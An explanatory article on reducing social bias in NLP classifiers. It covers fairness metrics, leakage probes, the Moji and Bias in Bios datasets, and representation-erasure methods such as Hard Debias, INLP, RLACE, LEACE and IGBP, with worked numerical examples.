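# Debiasing representations and debiasing training objectives in natural language processing

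## Bias in language systems and the two places to correct it

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems for handling human language, such as search engines, translators, filters for abusive posts, software that sorts job applications, and chatbots. Most of these systems learn from very large collections of text and pick up the habits of the people who wrote it. A system that associates nurses with women and surgeons with men may rate similar CVs from a man and a woman differently. Researchers use the term *bias* for differences in treatment by gender, race, dialect or religion that the task does not justify, and *debiasing* for attempts to reduce them.

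Debiasing methods fall into two families. *Representation debiasing* edits the vectors a model uses to represent text, so that nobody can infer a person's gender or race from them. *Objective debiasing* changes the quantity that training minimises, so that the trained model is less biased.

Most of the head-to-head evidence dates from 2021 to 2023, which is old for this field. It concerns classifiers built on encoders such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and none of those models can hold a conversation. The benchmarks are still in use, however. *KINDER*, a November 2026 paper on fair representations, reports results on the same two text datasets as the earlier comparisons and uses the same main measure of unfairness. The evidence is also narrow. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 273 papers and found that nearly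 half dealt with gender and over 90% with English.

### One biography, from text to prediction

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes the task of predicting a person's occupation from an online biography after removing the sentence that states it. Its example is an invented registered nurse named Nancy Lee. The rest of her biography says that "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and that she has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The right answer is *nurse*, but a careful reader might well consider surgeon, physician or dietitian.

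A classifier of the BERT era gets from the text to an answer in two steps. An *encoder* turns the text $x$ into a *representation* $h$, which in the standard small BERT is a vector of 768 numbers. A final layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per occupation. That gives one score per occupation, and the highest score becomes the prediction $\hat{y}$. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, write the whole classifier as

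$$f(x) = W \cdot \mathrm{enc}(x), \qquad h = \mathrm{enc}(x).$$

Training adjusts $W$, and sometimes the encoder too, to reduce the *loss*, which is a penalty averaged over the training biographies. The penalty grows as the model gives less probability to the right occupation. Experimenters often *freeze* the encoder, meaning they train only what sits on top of it.

A stereotype can enter through the encoder, which is trained on a large amount of human writing before it processes any biographies. It can also enter through the training examples. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set in which women make up 90.8% of the nurses and 14.8% of the surgeons. The word "she" therefore helps distinguish nurses from surgeons. Using it lowers the classifier's loss, and the ordinary loss has no term that penalizes this, so training pushes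 $W$ towards using it.

To test how much gendered words affect predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from their test biographies, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and reran their classifiers, which were simpler than BERT. Predictions changed for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used a plain list of the words present, 12.2% when it used averaged word vectors, and 4.6% when it was a recurrent neural network. The word-list classifier recognised some women as rappers only after their biographies were changed to use male words, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of these women as models.

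Deleting the gendered words narrowed the gaps between men and women while accuracy stayed about the same, but the remaining text still contained clues to gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50%, new classifiers identified the subject's gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% of the time with word lists and 68.2% of the time with the neural network. The clues included words such as "husband", "mother" and "women", along with many weaker ones that nobody could remove without deleting most of the biography. This is why there is interest in methods that work later in the pipeline.

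Representation debiasing modifies the representation $h$. Ravfogel and colleagues place a function $g$ between the encoder and the final layer and then retrain that layer, so the classifier becomes $f'(x) = W' \cdot g(\mathrm{enc}(x))$. Nancy Lee's text still contains "she", but if $g$ works as intended, the vector that reaches $W'$ no longer encodes it.

Objective debiasing changes the loss. An experimenter might give more weight to the rare examples of male nurses and female surgeons, or add a penalty that grows as the classifier's errors fall more on one gender than the other. Nancy Lee's vector may still encode her gender, but training is now less likely to produce a $W$ that uses it.

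### Fairness criteria and a worked example

A *protected attribute* ($z$) is a property of a person that should not affect how a system treats them. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the shared identity trait that determines membership of a social group, and adds that such groups are socially constructed and have contested boundaries. The experiments mostly ignore this complication and give $z$ two values.

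"Should not depend" can mean several things. *Demographic parity* asks that every group receive a given prediction at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=g) = P(\hat{y}=c \mid z=g') \quad \text{for all groups } g, g'.$$

*Equal opportunity* looks only at people whose true label is $c$, and asks that the classifier recognise them at the same rate whatever their group:

$$P(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c, z=g) = P(\hat{y}=c \mid y=c, z=g').$$

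Each side of the second equation is a *true positive rate* (TPR). Both criteria can be calculated from counts, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *fairlib*, a software library for fair classification. The positive rate is true plus false positives divided by everyone, and the TPR is true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. Suppose a classifier has to pick out the surgeons among 100 women and 100 men (the numbers are invented).

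| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" (true positives) | 12 | 40 |
| Surgeons labelled "other" (false negatives) | 8 | 10 |
| Others labelled "surgeon" (false positives) | 4 | 5 |
| Others labelled "other" (true negatives) | 76 | 45 |
| Positive rate | 16% | 45% |
| True positive rate for surgeons | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 85% |

The classifier misses 40% of female surgeons and 20% of male surgeons. Checking accuracy alone would not reveal this gap, because accuracy is slightly higher for women.

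If the classifier is corrected to recognise four more of the women surgeons, both TPRs are 80% and equal opportunity holds for surgeons. Demographic parity still fails badly, with 20% of women and 45% of men classified as surgeons, because the data contain 20 women surgeons and 50 men surgeons. To reach parity by relabelling women, the classifier would have to call 25 more of them surgeons, and at least 21 of those labels would be wrong because only four women surgeons remain unrecognised. Whether that is a reason to prefer equal opportunity depends on what one thinks of the labels. Equal opportunity is measured against the existing division of jobs, so if past discrimination produced that division, a classifier can satisfy the criterion perfectly without changing it.

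An unequal true positive rate (TPR) widens the existing gender imbalance in an occupation. In a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, a bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test set but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have drawn from a pool even more male than the profession.

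Most of the classification experiments measure equal opportunity. One reason is practical: with 28 occupations there is no single favourable outcome, but an experimenter can treat each occupation in turn as the positive class. For class $c$ the gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates. Han and colleagues combine the gaps over all $C$ classes by root mean square:

$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,g}-\mathrm{TPR}_{c,g'}\right)^2}, \qquad \text{Fairness} = 1-\mathrm{GAP}.$$

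From here on, "TPR gap" means this combined figure unless the text names a single class. In the table, the gap for "surgeon" is 0.20. The gap for "other" is 0.05, since the classifier gets 76 of 80 women and 45 of 50 men right. The root mean square of the two gaps is 0.146, so the fairness score is 0.854. The plain average of the gaps is 0.125. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses the root mean square because squaring gives more weight to the less fair classes, which have larger gaps. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score doesn't show that women do worse than men in one class and better in the other.

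### Leakage

The criteria above concern predictions. For representations the usual yardstick is *leakage*. After training the main classifier, the experimenter collects the vectors $h_i$ and trains a second, small classifier $q$, called a *probe*, to predict the protected attribute from them. Leakage is the probe's accuracy on $n$ examples that it has not seen:

$$\mathrm{Leakage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[q(h_i)=z_i\right].$$

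Encoders leak a lot of demographic information, even when they weren't trained to detect it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji goes with a sentence. From its vectors, their probes correctly predicted a tweeter's race label in 84.7% of cases, gender in 67.2% and age band in 67.1%. With two groups of equal size, guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

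The figure depends on the probe and its data. If 80% of the happy tweets come from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, a probe can identify the group with 80% accuracy from mood alone, which the vector is supposed to contain. Elazar and Goldberg therefore train and test their probes on balanced data. A linear probe finds only what a flat boundary can separate, so a low score is weak evidence about what a more flexible probe would find. The figure also depends on where leakage is measured. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) measures linear leakage at both the last hidden layer and the output scores.

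Leakage measures bias in a model's representations, while the TPR gap measures bias in its predictions. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that a good result on representations does not guarantee one on predictions.

### Moji and Bias in Bios

Two datasets carry most of the classification evidence.

*Moji* is a dataset of English tweets, each labelled happy or sad according to the emoji its writer used. The task is to predict that label from the text, from which the dataset's makers removed the emoji. The protected attribute is dialect, either African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). Han and colleagues use 100,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for development and 8,000 for testing. The training set is 40% happy-AAE, 10% happy-SAE, 10% sad-AAE and 40% sad-SAE. Each sentiment and each dialect makes up half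 of it, but the combinations are deliberately unbalanced. The test set has equal shares of all four.

With that design, a classifier could ignore mood, answer "happy" to every AAE tweet and to no SAE tweet, and still be right 80% of the time in training. In the test it would be right only 50% of the time. It would recognise every happy AAE tweet and no happy SAE tweet, giving a TPR gap of 1, the worst possible. Real classifiers show the same problem to a lesser degree. With frozen DeepMoji vectors and no debiasing, Han and colleagues measured 72.5% accuracy and a fairness score of 60.8%, a gap of about 0.39.

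Results on Moji are about dialect, although papers often call the attribute race or ethnicity. Elazar and Goldberg, whose set-up later papers follow, took their labels from an earlier project, which predicted them from the writer's location and the words of the tweets. They kept the cases with at least 80% confidence. The label is therefore a guess about the writer, based partly on the same words the classifier will read. Elazar and Goldberg describe this as an extreme case in which language strongly predicts the attribute.

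The Nancy Lee example illustrates the *Bias in Bios* dataset. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines beginning with a name, "is a" and a job title, and kept 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The largest group is professors, with 118,400 biographies, and the smallest is rappers, with 1,406. The median biography is 72 tokens long (a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark). The researchers used pronouns to assign binary gender labels, a simplification that they acknowledge leaves some people out. They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Later copies of the dataset are slightly smaller because some of the web pages have disappeared.

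The gender imbalance in Bias in Bios comes from the collected biographies themselves. Women are 92.9% of the dietitians in the training set, 49.4% of the physicians, 15.8% of the software engineers and 9.7% of the rappers. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and women's advantage in true positive rate (TPR) was 0.82 to 0.86 for the three original classifiers, and 0.71 to 0.74 after scrubbing. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured a TPR gap of 0.184 with frozen BERT vectors before any debiasing, at 80.9% accuracy.

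Debiasing can affect accuracy differently on the two test sets. Moji's test set breaks the link between dialect and mood, so a model that stops relying on dialect can gain accuracy. The Bias in Bios test set has the same skew as the training set, so gender remains a useful clue, and a method that removes it will probably lower accuracy.

### Measures on the model and measures on the task

Leakage and the TPR gap both assume a classifier and labelled data about people. Much of the work on language models uses other measures, which researchers divide into intrinsic and extrinsic. An *intrinsic measure* tests the language model itself, before anyone uses it for a task, while an *extrinsic measure*, such as the TPR gap, tests what the model does in a task. Usage varies, and Gupta and colleagues count tests that mask words in sentences as extrinsic, but these tests involve no task and so are intrinsic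 under the definition here. Four measures recur, and the first three are intrinsic.

**SEAT**, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, encodes short sentences containing words for two groups (*he*, *she*) or two stereotypes (*mathematics*, *poetry*). For each group sentence, it computes the average cosine similarity to one stereotype set minus the average similarity to the other. The score is the gap between the two groups' averages of this difference, divided by its standard deviation over all the group sentences. A score of zero means no association. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) give the formula in *FairLangProc*, a software package.

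StereoSet pairs each context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless completion. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. A second score measures how often the model ranks a meaningful completion above the meaningless one, which helps identify models that score near 50 only because they model language poorly.

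CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words for the group, such as a sentence about a poor person's habits and the same sentence about a rich person's. To score each sentence, the test masks the words that the pair shares, one at a time, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the masked words. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher total, and the ideal is 50.

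BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is an extrinsic measure of bias. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Half include enough context to settle the answer, and in the rest the correct choice is some version of "unknown" because the context is insufficient. Besides accuracy, BBQ measures how far the answers that name someone lean towards the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is ideal.

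A model can do well on one measure of bias and badly on another. *Fair Enough*, by Han and colleagues, cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias.

### How to sort the methods

Researchers usually classify debiasing methods by when they act. Shen and colleagues sort the 14 methods in *fairlib* into those that act before, during and after training. Gallegos and colleagues add a fourth stage for changes to how a finished model runs. This scheme helps an engineer who needs to know which part of the pipeline to change, but different sources can assign the same method to different stages. *Null It Out* introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly finds directions in $h$ that predict the protected attribute and removes them. *fairlib* lists INLP as acting after training, while Gupta and colleagues list it under debiasing during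 fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model for a particular use.

Others classify methods by their goal. In discussing their results, Han and colleagues group INLP with *adversarial training*, which trains the encoder against a rival network trained to recover the protected attribute from $h$. Both methods aim to produce vectors that do not reveal the attribute. Classifying methods by when they are applied separates the two, so adversarial training can fall into different categories in different papers.

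Most debiasing methods can be classified by what they change. Representation debiasing edits the vectors directly. Objective debiasing changes the loss that training minimises, as adversarial training does. Downsampling and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) also count as objective debiasing, because the loss is a weighted sum over the training examples. Downsampling discards examples from over-represented groups, which gives them a weight of zero. CDA adds copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped, which adds terms to the sum.

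Debiasing training objectives can be divided by their aim. A *representation-targeting objective* penalises protected information in the vectors. A *prediction-targeting objective* is a loss, weighting or sampling rule meant to equalise performance or outputs across groups.

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | After training | The vectors | Representation |
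| Adversarial training | During training | The loss | Representation |
| Equal-opportunity penalty | During training | The loss | Predictions |
| Reweighting, downsampling | Before training | Example weights in the loss | Predictions |

The second division helps in interpreting experiments. Suppose an equal-opportunity penalty reduces the TPR gap more than INLP does. This might be because retraining with a new loss works better than editing vectors afterwards, or because the penalty targets something close to the TPR gap while INLP targets leakage. Comparing only these two methods cannot separate the explanations. Adding adversarial training to the comparison can help, since it targets leakage, like INLP, but does so by training with a new loss, like the penalty.

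## Removing a protected attribute from the representation

Representation debiasing began with vectors for single words. Before BERT, many systems used a *word embedding*, a table that gives each word one fixed vector. Words with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The differences between vectors also carry meaning, so the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that, in a popular embedding built from Google News articles, the same step leads from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

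### Hard Debias

Hard Debias, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, treats gender as a direction in the space of word vectors. To find it, they took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because words have more than one use (as in "man the station"), so they took the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. The gender direction $g$ is this component, scaled to length 1.

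The first edit, *neutralising*, subtracts from a word vector $v$ its component along $g$ and rescales the result to length 1:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{v-(v\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert v-(v\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

The removal applies only to words that have no gender by definition, since "mother" should stay closer to "woman" than to "man". The researchers used dictionary definitions to identify 218 gendered words to leave unchanged. They then trained a classifier on that list to extend it to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries.

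The second edit, *equalising*, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutralised word is equally close to both. If $\nu$ is the average of the pair without its gender component, the two words become

$$\nu + \sqrt{1-\lVert \nu\rVert^2}\;g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu - \sqrt{1-\lVert \nu\rVert^2}\;g.$$

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of neutralising. The first coordinate represents gender, with female positive, and the second represents everything else. "She" is at (0.8, 0.6), "he" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), so the gender direction $g$ is (1, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so their dot products measure similarity, which is 0.96 between "nurse" and "she" and 0 between "nurse" and "he". Neutralising changes "nurse" to (0, 0.8), which is rescaled to (0, 1), and its similarity to both pronouns becomes 0.6.

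Suppose "grandmother" is at (0.8, 0.6), "grandfather" is at (−0.6, 0.8), and "babysit", already neutralised, is at (0, 1). "Babysit" has no gender component, yet it scores 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0.8 with "grandfather", because the grandparents also differ in the second coordinate. Equalising gives both grandparents the average second coordinate, 0.7, and first coordinates of 0.71 and −0.71, so "babysit" scores 0.7 with each. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out a drawback. English has the phrase "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother a regulation", and equalising erases that distinction.

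To test the method, they generated the 150 strongest analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and asked American crowd workers to rate them. A majority of raters called 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. For the female counterpart of "doctor", the original embedding gives "nurse" and the edited one gives "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

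### From words to sentences

Encoders such as BERT produce a new vector for every sentence, so there is no table to edit. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted the method with SentenceDebias. They collected real sentences containing gendered words from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken video reviews. For each sentence they made a twin with the gendered word swapped ("his fans walked out", "her fans walked out"), encoded both, and ran a principal component analysis on the results. The top $k$ components $v_1,\dots,v_k$ form the gender subspace, and the method subtracts that part of any new sentence vector $h$:

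$$\hat h = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h\cdot v_j)\,v_j.$$

Implementing the paper's centring formula literally would cancel the difference that the method is meant to find, because the formula subtracts from each vector the average for its own gender. Subtracting the midpoint of each pair, as Hard Debias does, keeps that difference.

SentenceDebias has no equalising step, because nobody could list all the sentence pairs that would need it. Hard Debias does not neutralise gendered words such as "grandmother", but SentenceDebias neutralises every sentence, including "she gave birth to me", because separating gendered sentences from neutral ones is too hard.

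Liang and colleagues' method reduced BERT's average absolute effect size on six SEAT gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256. With simple invented templates instead of real sentences, the average was 0.298. The improvement was modest and uneven. On one test, the score went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger association in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.1% on a film-review sentiment task and from 91.3% to 90.6% on a question-answering task. Liang and colleagues also had to re-estimate the subspace each time they fine-tuned the encoder. The method remains in use, and the 2025 software package by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues includes it.

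### Why words still group by gender

Hard Debias necessarily does well by its own definition of bias, a word's projection onto the gender direction, because it sets that projection to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked whether the remaining coordinates still reveal which words leaned male or female before debiasing.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "queen" that have a gender by definition. They used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the words' vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time after Hard Debias, compared with 99.9% before. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean with 88.88% accuracy after Hard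 Debias, compared with 98.25% before.

Gonen and Goldberg ran the same tests on an embedding from the other family of methods, which change the training objective. Its loss was designed to collect gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, which the user then discards. The classifier still reached 96.53% accuracy. Both methods had the same weakness because they relied on the same definition of bias.

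A little algebra explains the clustering. Before rescaling, removing $g$ changes the similarity of two words from $u\cdot v$ to

$$u\cdot v-(u\cdot g)(v\cdot g).$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender component of 327 occupation words had an average size of 0.08. Removing this component changes the similarity between two such words by 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Even for two words with components of 0.3, the change is only 0.09. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" after losing its link to "she". A program that screens CVs could learn to mark down that whole group of words without using an explicitly gendered word.

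Some of this closeness comes from the words' meanings. Ravfogel and colleagues note that "chemist" is close to other scientific words, which happened to lean male. The classification result is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't show where the remaining gender information lies. It could lie along other directions that ten word pairs were not enough to identify, or in nonlinear patterns.

### Iterative nullspace projection

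INLP deals with the other straight directions. It learns them from labelled data, so nobody has to think of word pairs. For an attribute with two values the procedure is:

1. Train a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the attribute from the current vectors.
2. Replace each vector $h$ by $h-\dfrac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$. Now $w\cdot h=0$ for every example, so the probe's score is the same for everyone. The vectors for which this holds make up the probe's *nullspace*.
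3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the larger group, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The successive projections combine into one matrix, which then applies to any new vector. Each round removes at most one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe word vectors. A linear probe's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. A linear probe scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing the differences between ten word pairs chosen by people. INLP also removed the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had found. However, the correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and the lean of its hundred nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852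 to 0.734, and a probe with one hidden layer still identified gender 85.0% of the time.

INLP also removes many dimensions. For BERT vectors of biographies, the researchers trained 300 successive probes, which can remove 300 of the 768 dimensions to hide a single binary attribute.

An invented example shows why one round is rarely enough. Suppose two groups of equal size have average vectors that differ by (1, 1). Over the whole dataset, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. A linear probe fitted by least squares gives more weight to the coordinate with lower variance, in a ratio of 4 to 1. Projecting away the direction (4, 1) leaves the group averages differing by (−0.18, 0.71), about half the original distance, so a second probe can still predict the group. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, along with any other information it held.

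### Removing the attribute in fewer dimensions

Each INLP probe looks for the best way to predict the attribute, which need not be the best direction to delete. In 2022 Ravfogel and three co-authors proposed RLACE, which chooses the deletion directly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor and a transformation of limited rank. In symbols, with $\ell$ the probe's loss,

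$$\max_{P}\;\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\,(w\cdot P h_i,\; z_i),$$

where $P$ ranges over projections that delete a fixed number of dimensions. The solution is the projection under which even the best linear probe does as badly as possible.

Erasure methods that delete fewer dimensions seem to reduce task accuracy less. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) compared erasure methods on frozen BERT vectors of biographies. Accuracy at predicting occupation was 79.9% with no erasure, 79.8% after RLACE, and 75.7% after INLP, which deletes more dimensions.

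A simpler method is to delete the direction in which the groups' averages differ. In the invented example, that direction is (1, 1), and deleting it makes the averages coincide after a single step and leaves one dimension. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applied this method to gender in word vectors. One projection protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, but INLP did better on a word-level version of SEAT.

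Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one step suffices. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. That in turn is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of the representation and the attribute:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)=0.$$

One half of the proof is short. It requires the loss to be *convex*, as the usual training losses are, meaning that the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses. Replacing each person's score from a linear probe with their group's average score therefore cannot raise the average loss. If the group averages are equal, everyone now has the same score, so some constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

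Many projections satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. Let $\mu$ be the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representation, and $\Pi$ the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)$. Then

$$h' = h-\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu).$$

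Read from right to left, the formula centres the vector and *whitens* it, so that all directions have equal variance. It then picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For two groups, writing $c$ for $\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)$, this reduces to

$$h' = h-\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\;c.$$

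Here $\Sigma^{-1}c$ is the weight vector of the least-squares probe, and $c$ is parallel to the difference between the group averages. LEACE therefore subtracts along the difference in averages, by an amount that the probe determines.

In the invented example, LEACE subtracts $0.8h_1+0.2h_2$ from both coordinates of a centred vector, while an ordinary orthogonal projection subtracts $0.5h_1+0.5h_2$. Both leave the groups with equal averages. The mean squared change is 1.6 for LEACE and 2.5 for the orthogonal projection, because LEACE subtracts less of the high-variance second coordinate. Choosing both the subspace and the direction in which points move to it makes the average change across the data smaller. Earlier work had assumed that erasure should use orthogonal projections, since these move any single point the shortest distance to a given subspace.

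### What linear erasure does and does not guarantee

Equal group averages give only limited protection. If group A lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point, both groups average (0, 0), but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B.

| Point | Group | $h_1h_2$ | $\lvert h_1+h_2\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
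| (1, 1) | A | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | B | −1 | 0 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance with the attribute is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the groups follow an XOR pattern, in which neither coordinate carries any information about the group by itself but the product of the two identifies it every time. So does $\lvert h_1+h_2\rvert$, which a neural network can compute with two hidden units.

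How much this matters depends on the layers that follow the edited vector. In the previous section's classifier, the only layer applied to $h$ is linear and cannot compute the product, but a network with further layers can. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE to every layer of a network in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

The theorem has a second gap, even for linear classifiers, because it covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex. Suppose group A has the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and group B has 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained with a convex loss gives every example the same score. But a rule that predicts B for positive values and A for negative ones is right for four of the six examples. The same rule gives a positive answer to two thirds of group B and one third of group A, so a classifier's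 decisions can violate demographic parity even when its average scores are equal across groups.

Finally, the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained on those same examples scores at chance by construction. Evidence about new people therefore has to come from a probe tested on fresh data.

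### Erasing nonlinear information

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), the method that Iskander and colleagues introduced in *Shielded Representations*, is a response to the XOR problem. It keeps the loop of INLP and replaces the linear probe with a small neural network. Let $f(h)$ be the network's score, positive for one group and negative for the other, so that zero means it considers the two equally likely. Each vector moves towards the nearest point where the score would be zero if the network were linear around it:

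$$h' = h-\frac{f(h)}{\lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla f(h).$$

When $f$ is linear, this edit is the INLP projection. Otherwise the gradient $\nabla f$ and the direction of the edit vary from point to point, so a round does not necessarily remove a dimension from the space.

The step comes from a loss designed for the purpose, $\tfrac12 f(h)^2$. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is close to zero wherever the probe is confident and correct, so using it would move the vectors that most clearly encode gender the least.

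In one round on the XOR points, a probe with the score $f(h)=\lvert h_1+h_2\rvert-1$ gives 1 to group A and −1 to group B. The formula moves the A point (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and moves (1, −0.8), a slightly displaced member of group B, to (1.4, −0.4). Both new points have coordinates that sum to 1, so the probe scores them 0. A new probe could still tell them apart by the difference between their coordinates, which is 0 for the first and 1.8 for the second, so the procedure repeats.

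Iskander and colleagues compared IGBP with INLP, RLACE and a kernel version of RLACE, which erases information within one chosen family of curved patterns. The table gives leakage, in per cent, for new probes trained after erasure. The biographies are from Bias in Bios and were encoded with a frozen BERT. The tweets are the dialect ones also used in Moji and were encoded with DeepMoji.

| Method | Word vectors, linear probe | Word vectors, nonlinear probe | Biographies, nonlinear probe | Tweets, nonlinear probe |
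|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 62.3 |
| RLACE | 53.8 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 61.9 |
| Kernel version of RLACE | 60.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 73.6 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 56.5 |

On the word vectors, all four methods limit a linear probe to 60% accuracy or less, and only IGBP substantially reduces the accuracy of a nonlinear probe. The kernel method is designed to remove nonlinear information, but its protection against one kind of nonlinear pattern did not carry over to other kinds.

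IGBP also made classification of the biographies fairer, lowering the TPR gap from 0.156 to 0.099, while accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.8%. On the tweets, the gap fell from 0.302 to 0.092 and accuracy from 73.9% to 72.9%.

These are good results, but a probe with 70% accuracy still finds a lot of information about the protected attribute, and there is no proof that a stronger probe would not find more. Leakage figures for nonlinear probes are also fragile. After INLP, the nonlinear probe in the table identified the gender lean of word vectors 94.4% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same data and the same type of probe, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, but reported accuracy no better than chance. The two teams' settings must have differed, and someone who read only one of the papers would overestimate how reliable its figure is.

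IGBP is slower to apply than LEACE and INLP because it has to pass every new vector through the whole series of stored probes, whereas the other two each end in one fixed linear operation. It also needs enough labelled data to train good probes. In tests with wider and deeper probe networks, the TPR gap shrank only slightly further, and accuracy dropped by at most 1.2 points.

### What removal costs the task

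Each of these methods deletes part of the vector, with no guarantee that the deleted part contained information only about the protected attribute. In the earlier example, the group averages differ by (1, 1) and the coordinates have variances of 1 and 4, so erasure leaves only the difference between the coordinates, $h_1-h_2$. If the task label covaries only with the first coordinate, this difference still contains the task signal, but it also contains all the noise of the second coordinate, which raises the variance from 1 to 5. A linear predictor can then explain only a fifth as much of the variation in the task label as before.

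The general rule has a neat form. Take the covariance of the whitened vectors with the task label and with the attribute, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two. Erasing the attribute's direction leaves a share of the linear task signal equal to

$$1-\cos^2\theta.$$

At a right angle the task loses nothing. If the two directions coincide, it loses everything. In the example $\cos^2\theta$ is 0.8.

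This share is the same for every linear eraser that deletes only that direction, because the outputs of any two such erasers differ by an invertible linear map. A freely retrained final layer can undo that difference. LEACE's smaller edits therefore matter most when the layers above are not retrained, or when regularisation penalises large weights.

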